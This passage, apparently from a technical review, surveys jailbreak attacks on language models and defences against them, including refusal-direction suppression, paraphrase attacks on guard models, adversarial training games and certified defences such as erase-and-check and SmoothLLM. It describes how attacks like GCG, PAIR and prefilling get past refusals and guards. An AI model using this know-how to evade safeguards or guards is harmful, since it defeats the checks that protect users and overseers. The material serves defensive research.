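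A further test suggests that, in at least one case, this weakening caused the attack to succeed and was not just a side effect. An attack on a version of Gemma2-9B succeeded 82% of the time and cut the signal by 96.4%. When the researchers restored the signal while the model was replying, the success rate fell to zero. When they added a random vector of the same size instead, the rate was 80%.

### Refused prompts with an escape nearby

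Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured how often a modest rewording undoes a refusal. The study used 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, all asking for things like ransom notes or malicious code. Heverin tested 25 variants of each prompt from five families, such as giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical, then read the replies and sorted them into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

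| Model | Variants that got partial or full compliance | Prompts with at least one such variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3% | 31.8% |

The second column is higher because each prompt had 25 chances to fail. If every variant had an independent 4.4% chance of escaping, about 67% of the GPT-4o prompts would have had at least one escape. The actual figure was much lower because the escapes were concentrated in a minority of prompts, which averaged about four each, while the rest had none.

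Heverin summarises each neighbourhood with a measure called Refusal Boundary Entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of variants with outcome i. If all 25 variants lead to refusals, H is 0. If 21 lead to refusals and four to full compliance, H is about 0.63 with logarithms to base 2. The median prompt had an entropy of 0 on both models. Entropy measures disagreement rather than danger, though, and a prompt whose variants all succeeded would also score 0. It is therefore useful only alongside the rate of compliance.

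Success depended more on the material requested than on the style of rewording. Variants asking for ransom notes succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while those asking for malware code never succeeded on either model. Franco found similarly large differences between topics on newer models.

Some of these escapes may not meet the definition used for escape cost. One family of variants called for a more abstract answer and another added restrictions, such as no operational content, so the reply may no longer have served the original purpose. The study also did not send the unchanged prompt 25 times as a control, so random sampling may explain some of the switches. But the study did not search for the best edit, and an adaptive attacker might have found escapes for more of the prompts.

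GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The arithmetic still applies to any test that tries one wording per request, because such a test will miss most prompts for which only a few similar wordings get past the safeguard.

### Building several independent ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in current models fails open, like an electronic lock that unlocks when the power is cut, because suppressing one direction is often enough to produce a harmful answer. Their training method tries to give the model several directions, each of which can cause a refusal by itself.

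The method repeats three steps:

1. Find a direction in the current model whose removal stops it refusing, and whose addition makes it refuse harmless prompts.
2. Remove this direction, and all those found earlier, from the model's activations on harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts anyway.

To remove the directions, the researchers replace each list of activations h with

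h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything found so far. If the refusal directions were the first two of three axes, (3, 4, 5) would become (0, 0, 5). The model can't use the first two numbers to refuse, so it has to learn to refuse with the third.

A model could satisfy this training by refusing everything. The researchers therefore also penalise it for drifting from its original answers to harmless prompts, with nothing removed from its activations. They minimise

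L_safe + λL_util,

where L_safe is low when the model refuses harmful prompts and L_util is low when its harmless answers stay the same. With λ at 0, Gemma2-2B complied with only 40.8% of harmless test prompts. With λ at 2 it complied with 94.5%, and the average attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 1.8%. The main experiments used λ = 1 and ten rounds of training.

Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the defence reduced the average success rate of six jailbreaks from 28% to 1.6%. With four competing defences, the average rates were between 2.1% and 11.1%. The difference from the best of these, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, was not statistically significant.

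The researchers ran adaptive attacks (GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR) from scratch on every trained model, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time on any model. Trying 7,200 random variations of each prompt succeeded more often, on 14% of prompts for Llama2-7B and 12% for Gemma2-2B, down from 98% and 82%.

Some attacks still worked much more often. A fixed method of scrambling requests succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma2-9B, down from 82% before training. Attackers who could write the first few words of the model's reply succeeded more than 80% of the time on Llama3-8B, although three of the other models withstood this well. The training was meant to protect against edited prompts, whereas writing part of the reply requires a different kind of access.

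The internal tests support the claim of redundancy, with some qualifications. Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama3-8B raised the success rate of unaltered harmful prompts only from 0% to 1%. In a version trained with just the latest direction removed in each round, the rate rose to 97%. But a new search of the fully trained model found another direction whose removal raised the rate to 17%. Only five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful prompts, and jailbreaks weakened those five by 10% to 58%. None of the six attacks was designed to suppress them all at once, which an attacker with the weights could try.

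The training made models refuse more harmless prompts that sound alarming. On prompts of this kind from XSTest, average compliance fell from 92.4% to 79.6%, and compliance by Llama2-7B, which was already cautious, fell from 72% to 46%. Coalson and Hong report a higher figure of 88.5% for harmless prompts overall because they average these results with those for ordinary requests. They tested only 50 XSTest prompts and used the other 200 in training, so compliance might be lower on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. General accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and an average conversation score fell from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10.

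Other defences often made models refuse more harmless requests than fail-closed training did. On Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model, fail-closed training cut average attack success from 46% to 1.9% and raised compliance on XSTest from 94% to 100%. DeepRefusal, which trains with only one direction removed, cut attack success to 0.7% but lowered XSTest compliance to 38%. None of these experiments included a reasoning model, whose refusals may work differently.

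### Teaching a guard to give paraphrases the same score

Small changes in wording can also flip guard models. One guard gave the harmless refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41 and classified it as unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) trained six open guards to give such paraphrases similar scores.

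They took responses from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and had a small language model reword each one in several ways. The same model then discarded rewordings that changed the meaning. If a set has n paraphrases with safety scores p₁ to pₙ, the training minimises

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where p̂ is a common target. The target comes from the guard's own scores, so the method needs no human labels.

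Pinneri and Louizos choose the training target for a set of paraphrases by converting their scores to log-odds and checking whether they stretch further upwards or downwards. If a few scores are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few are unusually low, it is the 75th, and if the set is roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th. Suppose five paraphrases score 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.95. The two high scores raise the mean to 0.44, but the target is the 25th percentile, 0.22, so training pulls the scores of the two passing paraphrases down towards those the guard would block.

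Training with the mean made the guards more consistent in many cases, but partly by raising their scores. Consistency alone does not show that a guard is accurate, because one that labels everything safe is perfectly consistent. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, fell when training used the mean or the median and generally rose with the asymmetric rule.

| Guard | Average label-flip rate | BeaverTails accuracy |
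|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The label-flip rate is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. The averages in the table give equal weight to three groups of responses, those the guard first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. For the larger Llama Guard, the rates for these groups before training were 50%, 83% and 0.25%, so the average of 44.5% is not the share of all responses that flipped.

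The flip rate for clearly unsafe responses matters most for security, since those flips let harmful text through. Training reduced this rate, but it can also make the guard consistently wrong. If most paraphrases of a harmful response fool the guard and only one gets a low score, the rule uses the 75th percentile and trains the guard to make the same mistake on every paraphrase.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles missing from training, including legalese and pirate talk. They conclude that the improvement generalises, but the detailed results are more mixed. For the larger Llama Guard, the flip rate fell from 58% to 37% among clearly unsafe responses but rose from 6.5% to 10% among clearly safe ones, where a flip can block a harmless response. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate fell from 20% to 17% among clearly unsafe responses and rose from 19% to 27% among clearly safe ones.

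Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, by up to 3.3 percentage points. This measure combines missed harm with false alarms, so it doesn't separately show any increase in over-refusal. The paraphrases came from a model asked to reword text, and no attacker searched for wordings that the trained guards would get wrong. The guards judged the main model's responses, which an attacker controls less than the user's prompts.

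### Training against a learned attacker

A developer can train a second model to look for edits that get past the safeguard, instead of generating paraphrases in advance. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) use a method called AdvGame to train an attacker and a defender at the same time. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. A judge model checks that each rewrite keeps the original purpose, and one that fails can't rank above one that passes.

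| Original request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | reply with safe, related information | get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | comply | get the defender to avoid answering |

With the aims in the table, the game is not zero-sum, and the attacker has to disguise one kind of request as the other. In a zero-sum game, the attacker would gain from anything that made the defender's reply worse, including gibberish. Paulus and colleagues argue that this would make the attacker's task too easy, and that the defender would learn little about telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

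The judge compares pairs of replies instead of giving each a mark, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one. Each player is then trained towards the winners. The defender maximises the average of

R(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where R is the implied reward for reply y to prompt x, and π and π₀ are the probabilities of that reply under the current and original models. The second term discourages large changes to the model. The attacker has a similar objective, which keeps its edits close to natural language. The defence is therefore aimed at readable attacks, not at strings of odd tokens.

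Wen and colleagues made a different choice in MAGIC, where the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus for using the right format. The defender gains or loses one amount according to whether its reply is safe, and another according to whether it refused the right requests. If both amounts are 1 and the judge treats gibberish as safe but not as a refusal, the defender's rewards are:

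| Original request | Refusal | Gibberish | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmless | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The objection about gibberish applies only in part here. On a harmful request, the attacker earns more reward when the defender produces gibberish than when it refuses, but earns the most when it gives a harmful answer. A larger problem is that the listed rewards don't depend on whether a rewrite keeps the original request's purpose. An attacker could turn a harmless request into a harmful one, and the defender would lose reward for correctly refusing it.

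Both teams ran automated attacks on the models they had trained, which makes these adaptive tests. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, on harmful requests from HarmBench, were:

| Attack | Paulus and colleagues, before → after | Wen and colleagues, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% → 7.2% | 44.4% → 25.3% |
| TAP, a tree search over rewrites | 48.8% → 10.0% | 63.8% → 35.6% |
| GCG | 61.6% → 25.3% | 43.9% → 11.3% |

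The two columns of results are not directly comparable, because attacks on the same model succeed at quite different rates even before training, so the tests must differ. Within each column, training clearly helped, but a substantial share of attacks still worked. The strongest attack on MAGIC's defender succeeded 55% of the time, down from 75% before training. In a test with multi-turn conversations, attackers eventually succeeded on 85% of requests, down from 95%.

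AdvGame's side effects depended on the model. Qwen's compliance with disguised but harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, fell from 100% to 94.4%. Llama 3.1's fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, even though its compliance on XSTest rose slightly. General knowledge scores barely changed for either model. With MAGIC, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance on WildJailbreak fell by about two points, and its score on a difficult science test fell by three. The 14-billion-parameter version lost more than five points of compliance, and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 38% to 31%.

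It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the game. When Paulus and colleagues trained only the defender, against an attacker that had learned the output format but not how to jailbreak, attack success rose only from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, but from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Technical choices had a bigger effect. Without a moving average of recent weights to generate the training examples, the two rates were 19.9% and 49.5%.

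The evidence for the non-zero-sum design is also indirect. The closest comparison is with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game. The most similar version of AdvGame had a HarmBench success rate of 14.9%, against 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. But that version also used separate models for the two players, so the non-zero-sum design may not be the cause of even this small difference.

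In MAGIC, training the attacker as well as the defender mainly reduced over-refusal. A defender trained against a frozen attacker let through 12.7% of WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 19.8% for the full method, but it complied with only 81% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 94.5%. Training against a frozen attacker may be enough to make a model refuse more often, but an attacker that keeps changing can do more to help it learn which prompts to refuse.

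### What an equilibrium promises after training stops

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can choose its response to every input separately. As with MAGIC's safety theorem, real models don't meet this condition, because they share one set of weights across all prompts.

In the idealised game, the defender's best reply to each prompt is the same whatever the attacker does. The attacker matters in practice because its choices determine which prompts are used to train the shared weights. The proof also lets the defender's reply depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, but a deployed model receives only the rewritten prompt. If that prompt could have come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best reply depends on how often attackers send it.

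Even an exact equilibrium of AdvGame would not rule out harmful answers. The penalty for moving away from the original model leads to a solution in which the probability of each reply is proportional to

π₀(y|x) e^(R(x, y)/β).

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a harmful reply or a safe one, and β is 0.1, as in the experiments. If the safe reply earns 1 more unit of reward, the probability of the harmful reply falls to about 0.005%. If it earns only 0.2 more, the probability falls only to 12%. The defense also depends on the judge that supplies the rewards, because training does not penalize the defender for harm that the judge misses.

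Training stops before anyone has shown that it reached this solution. AdvGame's runs ended after 48 hours or 1,000 steps. Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, and concluded that the game gradually settled into an equilibrium. Their results support the narrower claim that their attacker had stopped finding many attacks that worked. Other attacks still worked, including the one that succeeded 55% of the time.

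The same applies to AdvGame. Its own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests to the trained Qwen model, while GCG succeeded on 25.3%. A levelled-off training curve shows only that one learning method has stopped finding changes of strategy that benefit the attacker, whereas at a true equilibrium no allowed change would do so.

### Training a guard to judge the whole text

Some attacks leave a harmful request intact and add text that leads a guard to judge something harmless instead. In an October 2026 study, Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, trained a guard called Shieldstral to resist them. The training target for a text c is

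max(f₀(c), the highest f₀(s) for any part s),

where f₀ is the original guard's score for harm. If a request scores 0.95 by itself, the added passage scores 0.02 and the whole text scores 0.05, the target is 0.95. The trained guard should therefore give a text at least as high a score as its most harmful part.

Evasion fell from 75.0% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another on families of attack that Kanwat had kept out of training. These rates count only harmful texts that the guard catches when they are undisguised. The guard caught just under half of the harmful texts in the clean test sample, and training did not improve this.

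Kanwat also trained a version to copy the original guard's score for the request alone. That version resisted the attacks nearly as well, but it learned to ignore whatever came after the request. When a harmful passage followed harmless text, it flagged only 0.8% of cases. Taking the maximum avoided this problem, and the main version flagged every case in the same test.

The training worsened Shieldstral's measured performance only slightly. A general measure of how well it separates harmful from harmless text fell from 0.810 to about 0.802. On a set of harmless prompts that guards often block, the share it flagged rose from 51.5% to between 52.0% and 54.3%. The samples were too small to confirm that the losses stayed within the limits Kanwat had set in advance. Similar training worsened Llama Guard 3's performance much more. It flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained a harmless version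 of the added material, up from 2.4% before the training.

Kanwat then tested adaptive attackers on 50 harmful texts. Trying a long list of known forms of the attack evaded the trained guard on only four texts. A search that used the guard's score to choose each new attempt evaded it on 47, with at most 300 queries per text. The untrained guard had failed on all 50. GCG, which used the trained guard's weights, evaded it on all 20 texts tried.

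Most of the successful searches used an arrangement of the text that was rare in training. But on 26 of the 47 texts, a search that added only ordinary harmless text also succeeded, so the remaining weakness is not limited to the trick that the training addressed. Combining the same training with reserved tokens that mark the start and end of the untrusted text cut the search's successes from 47 to 34. Kanwat did not run GCG against that version.

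## Certificates for small changes

Kanwat trained a guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part, but a long search still got past it. An operator can also apply this rule directly by running the guard on parts of the text. For some kinds of edit, this leads to a certificate, which is a lower bound on the size of the smallest edit that gets through. The bound holds regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge of the system.

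### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that protects against an attacker who leaves a harmful request intact and adds tokens to it. In the simplest case, the attacker adds them at the end. The operator chooses a number d and runs a safety filter on the whole text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on until d tokens are gone. If the filter flags any version, the operator blocks the text.

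Suppose the crime publisher's filter recognises "Who is the murderer?" as a request for a spoiler. A reader hides the question from the filter by adding six nonsense tokens to the end. After six deletions, the filter checks the question alone and flags it. This happens whichever six tokens the reader chose and however long it took to find them.

To prove this, let P be a harmful request and s a suffix of at most d tokens, and suppose the attacker submits P followed by s. One of the versions the operator checks omits the last |s| tokens, which leaves P. If the filter flags P, the operator blocks the text. If the filter is randomized and flags P with probability p, the operator blocks the text with probability at least p, because the other checks can only make blocking more likely. Averaged over a set of requests, the share blocked under attack is therefore at least the share the filter flags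 when nobody attacks.

An operator can therefore work out the guarantee by testing the filter on undisguised requests. Kumar and colleagues did this with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, flagged 92% of them. A version of the much smaller DistilBERT, trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the remaining 120. Even with a perfect score on 120 requests, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%, and it could be higher still on requests from another source.

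The bound also applies to only one attempt at a time. If a randomized filter flags a request 92% of the time, an attacker who submits it ten times could have a 57% chance of getting it through at least once.

### The price of checking every remainder

Protection against a suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for the full text and one for each deletion. An attacker who can insert a block of tokens anywhere forces the operator to try every position too. For a 30-token text and blocks of up to three tokens, that makes 88 checks. If the attacker can scatter the three tokens, the operator has to delete every possible set of up to three, which takes

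1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526

checks. For up to 20 scattered tokens in a 50-token text, the number is above 47 trillion.

Checking a prompt with DistilBERT on one graphics processor took Kumar and colleagues 0.32 seconds on average when they allowed for two added tokens scattered through it, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six. Suffixes are much easier to check for, because the operator could check every version of the text made by cutting tokens from the end. A 500-token message would need 500 checks, and the certificate would cover a suffix of any length.

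However, every check is another chance to block a harmless message. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless messages and 4,526 checks would block nearly all of them. Real errors overlap because the checked versions of a message differ by only a few tokens, so fewer messages would be blocked. The researchers also trained DistilBERT to accept shortened harmless prompts. When the filter checked for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, about 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. ChatGPT wrote these prompts on topics such as solar energy and Marie Curie, so the results are weak evidence about harmless requests that sound alarming.

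The operator can save time by checking only some of the shortened texts, but this gives up the certificate. When Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of them, they still caught more than 90% of the attacks that GCG had found against the filter, which used suffixes of up to 20 tokens. For a 20-token suffix, the sample contained the request without its suffix only 30% of the time, so deleting part of a suffix must often be enough to break it.

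### A majority vote over damaged copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on the fragility of GCG suffixes. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the characters in a suffix cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The method makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and sends them all to the model. A judge marks each reply as jailbroken or not, and the system picks a reply at random from the majority side.

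Let α be the probability that one damaged copy gets a safe reply. The copies are independent, so the probability that the vote is safe is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With five copies and α at 0.8, the terms for three, four and five safe copies are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, and the vote is safe with probability 0.942. But if α is 0.4, the vote is safe with probability only 0.317, so voting does worse than a single copy.

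Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and on 51% to Llama 2. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies cut the rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. However, every copy requires another full reply from the model, and changing characters makes the model less accurate. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

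The formula also assumes the judge's labels are correct. An operator with a perfect judge could return any reply marked safe, without a vote. Real judges make mistakes. Robey and colleagues found that at high levels of damage, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several judges counted that as a jailbreak.

Erase-and-check blocks a text if it flags even one shortened version as harmful, rather than taking a majority vote. This works because attackers have little reason to make harmless prompts look harmful. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened versions could certify safety only against suffixes at most half as long.

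### What the vote assumes about the attack

The operator needs a value for α to turn the formula into a guarantee. Robey and colleagues get one by assuming that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Then α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix.

Changing 24 random characters in a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character attack suffix changes ten suffix characters on average. If the attack fails once six suffix characters change (k = 6), about 97.8% of copies are safe, and a majority vote of five copies is almost certain to be safe. If k is 12, only 25% of copies are safe, and the vote is safe about 11% of the time. (These figures ignore the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.) The guarantee depends on k, a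 property of the attack that the attacker chooses and the operator can't see.

Erase-and-check's proof covers every suffix up to the stated length, whereas SmoothLLM's covers only suffixes that are fragile enough.

### When some attacks survive the damage

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna with prompts from GCG and PAIR. Success fell as they changed more characters, but it never reached zero. They therefore propose a weaker condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak still works with a probability of at most ε. This gives

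α ≥ (1 − ε) × the probability that at least k changes land in the suffix,

and the vote works as before. Setting ε to zero gives the original guarantee.

The operator first picks a tolerable ε, such as 5%, and then needs a k to go with it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measure how often attacks survive different numbers of changes and fit a curve of the form ae^(−bk) + c. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the fit was

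0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which drops below 5% at k = 6. In the 240-character example, α is then at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.93. The researchers recommend ten copies for a 95% guarantee. By their formula, three copies would already give 98.6%.

The algebra is correct if the condition holds for the suffix in question, but a fitted curve can't establish that because it averages over many attacks. Suppose 19 suffixes in 20 always fail after six changes and the twentieth never does. The average success rate is 5%, but the twentieth suffix gets through however many copies the operator makes. As the number of copies grows, the formula's guarantee rises towards 100%, while the true protection rate stays at about 95%.

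The fit is also rough. The researchers give a second curve for Llama 2, which covers changes to a run of neighbouring characters instead of scattered ones. At k = 0 no characters have been changed, so the two curves should agree, but one gives a success rate of 30.5% and the other 20.8%.

The biggest difficulty is that the measurements cover only existing attacks. An attacker who knows about the vote can look for suffixes that survive more damage. Robey and colleagues tried a version of GCG aimed at a stand-in for their defence, and it did no better than the ordinary version. That is encouraging, but one failed search doesn't give a lower bound. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their parameters may not carry over to other attacks and models. Their result is better understood as a prediction about known attacks than as a certificate.

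### Certified semantic smoothing

A vote can also produce a guarantee that requires no assumption about the attack. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide some of the user's tokens instead of damaging characters. Their method keeps k randomly chosen tokens from a message of N, along with the whole system prompt and formatting, and stops the model from attending to the rest. The model decides whether to refuse what is left. The method repeats this with many random samples and takes the majority decision.

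If an attacker replaces r of the tokens, the probability that a sample contains none of the replacements is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

When each sample keeps 20 of 100 tokens and the attacker edits 3, ρ is (80 × 79 × 78)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 51%. That share of samples contains none of the edited tokens, so the model gets the same input as it would without the edit and its decision can't change. In the worst case, the attacker flips every decision in the other 49%.

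If the model refuses a share p of the samples from the original message, it still refuses at least p − (1 − ρ) of the samples after the edit. A majority is still refused if that share exceeds one half, so p must be above 1.5 − ρ, which is 99.2% in this example. The certified radius R is the largest r that meets this condition.

The model therefore has to recognise a harmful request almost every time with four-fifths of its tokens missing. Keeping only ten tokens would lower the required share to 77%, but the model would see even less of the request. Cheng and colleagues address this by training the model on messages with hidden tokens. The operator must also estimate p from samples. In the example, the model would have to refuse all of about 850 samples to establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 99.2%. The researchers used 100,000 samples, and their full set of certification runs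 took about 450 hours of processor time.

Unfortunately, the theorem in the paper doesn't match its proof. If p_A and p_B are the shares of the winning and losing decisions, the proof arrives at

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ),

which is the condition above in another form. The theorem states p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, which is weaker by a full unit. With ρ at 51%, the right-hand side of the stated version is negative, so any majority at all would count as certified.

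The correct condition can hold only if ρ is above one half. When the method keeps 70% of the tokens, even a single edited token is missing from only 30% of samples, so no edit can be certified. The paper nevertheless reports an average radius of 14.6 tokens at that setting. The results for GCG on Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| Tokens kept | GCG success | Reported average radius | Largest radius the proof allows | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
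|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% | 22.5 | 1 | 68.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 18.4 | 0 | 86.5% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 14.6 | 0 | 94.1% |

The weaker condition doesn't explain the figures either. With 70% of tokens kept and 100,000 samples, it would allow a radius of at most seven. The paper also reports a certified accuracy of 89.4% at this setting, meaning the share of requests that the system refuses with a valid certificate. This figure is unsupported if the certificates are invalid.

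The attack success rates are measurements and don't depend on the theorem, so hiding tokens may well be a useful defence. Without it, GCG succeeded 84.2% of the time and accuracy on harmless tasks was 96.5%. A corrected certificate would cover one or two edits at settings where the model still works reasonably well, and somewhat more if the model can manage with very little text. Even when only 10% of tokens remain, the limit is six edits, whereas the paper reports a median of 28. At that setting, the model scored 34.2% on a general knowledge test, about half its score with most tokens visible.

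### Damaging a prompt and then repairing it

Random damage makes prompts harder to read, which is one reason why voting harms ordinary answers.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead takes the vote over the model's answers to rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, combine the two approaches. They change characters or words at random in each copy of the prompt, then repair the copy by spelling correction, translation, summarising or paraphrasing. The model answers each repaired copy, and a majority vote over the answers decides the outcome.

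Their theorem concerns any vote of this kind. The vote is safe with a probability of at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

With ten copies and ε at 5%, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial formula requires only about 0.70, although the researchers call their bound tight. With two copies, which they suggest as a faster setting, the bound requires α to be above 1, so it guarantees nothing. More importantly, α is again the chance that a single copy defeats the attack, and the theorem gives no way to determine it for an unseen attack.

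The experiments are more informative. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. For the last two defences, it uses the versions that learn which repair or rewrite to apply. PAIR was the only attack that adapted to each defence.

| Defence | GCG success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Adaptive PAIR success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 60% | 32% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 34% | 6% | 34.4% |
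| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 53% | 28% | 31.3% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 46% | 16% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 1.0% | 38% | 12% | 58.0% |

Disrupt-and-rectify kept most of the model's usefulness and nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks. Erase-and-check did better against the two attacks that write readable prompts, but the model followed little more than half as many instructions, a much larger loss than Kumar and colleagues found with simple harmless questions. With disrupt-and-rectify, a reply took 7.7 seconds using ten repaired copies, compared with 0.7 seconds without the defence.

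### Rewording, and requests that the filter misses

AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines different jailbreak strategies, still succeeded at least a third of the time against every defence in the table. Attacks like this can replace the wording of the request, and the certificates don't cover that.

Erase-and-check can't recover "Who is the murderer?" by deleting words from the reader's question about which character would miss the reunion dinner, because that question rewords the original instead of adding to it. The method doesn't cover even the replacement of one word by a synonym, and Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work. Certified semantic smoothing does cover replacements, but a full rewording replaces nearly every token. Its proof also compares messages position by position, so inserting one word at the start counts as changing almost the whole message.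 SmoothLLM changes some of the letters in a message, but the dinner question is still readable with a few wrong letters and has no fragile suffix to break.

An attacker can also leave the request intact and put a long story in front of it. Erase-and-check covers this in principle, but the number of checks rises quickly with the length of the story. If a 30-token request follows a 200-token story, an operator who allows for an added block of up to 200 tokens anywhere in the text needs 26,101 checks.

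No certificate corrects the underlying classifier's mistakes. When Llama 2 acts as the filter, the certificate doesn't cover 8% of the AdvBench requests, which may get through unchanged. The same is true of any rewording that the filter fails to recognise. Erase-and-check does prove that a short suffix can't hide a request the filter would otherwise catch. The attacker then has to find a wording that the filter misses without any suffix, and Franco's results on current models suggest that attackers have the most success by changing how a request is presented.

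## Measuring what an evasion costs the attacker

A certificate bounds the size of the smallest edit that gets past a safeguard. Developers also need to know how much work it takes to find such an edit, because the search is often the largest part of the attacker's work.

### Small edits that take a long search

Suppose a 20-word request has 200,000 one-word variants, only one of which passes, and the attacker can't learn anything from the refusals about which one it is. Finding it will take about 100,000 attempts on average. Another attacker might spend a minute putting the same request inside a long story copied from a website, adding hundreds of words, and succeed on the first attempt.

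Edit size and search effort therefore need separate measures. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from an open model with 8 billion parameters. A search that adds only 20 tokens to each request had used 521 trillion calculations per request by the time it succeeded on half of the requests. Ready-made templates that recast the whole request had used 41 trillion per request at the same success rate.

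### Computing as a unit of effort

Cryptographers rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computing it takes to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, and report results in trillions (TFLOPs). The count doesn't depend on the speed of the attacker's hardware, and it puts very different attacks on one scale.

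Running a text through a model takes about

2NL

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens. Some attacks also calculate how each token affects the result, which takes roughly twice as much again. The study compared three attacks:

| Attack | Access it needs | Computing at each step |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | the model's weights | 128 trial runs of the target, a gradient calculation and one reply |
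| PAIR | the model's replies | one reply and a run of a second model that rewrites the request |
| JailBroken | the model's replies | one reply, since the templates already exist |

Each step also includes a run of the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens. Under these rules, for a target of the same size and typical text lengths, a JailBroken step takes about 36 TFLOPs and a GCG step about 246. The judge accounts for 32 TFLOPs of each, although a human attacker could read the reply instead. Without the judge, a GCG step would take about 53 times as much compute as a JailBroken step, rather than about seven times.

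The published totals are about a quarter of what these rules give. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the reported compute for JailBroken is 9.2 TFLOPs, less than the rules give for a single step. Comparisons between attacks are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

### The risk-compute curve

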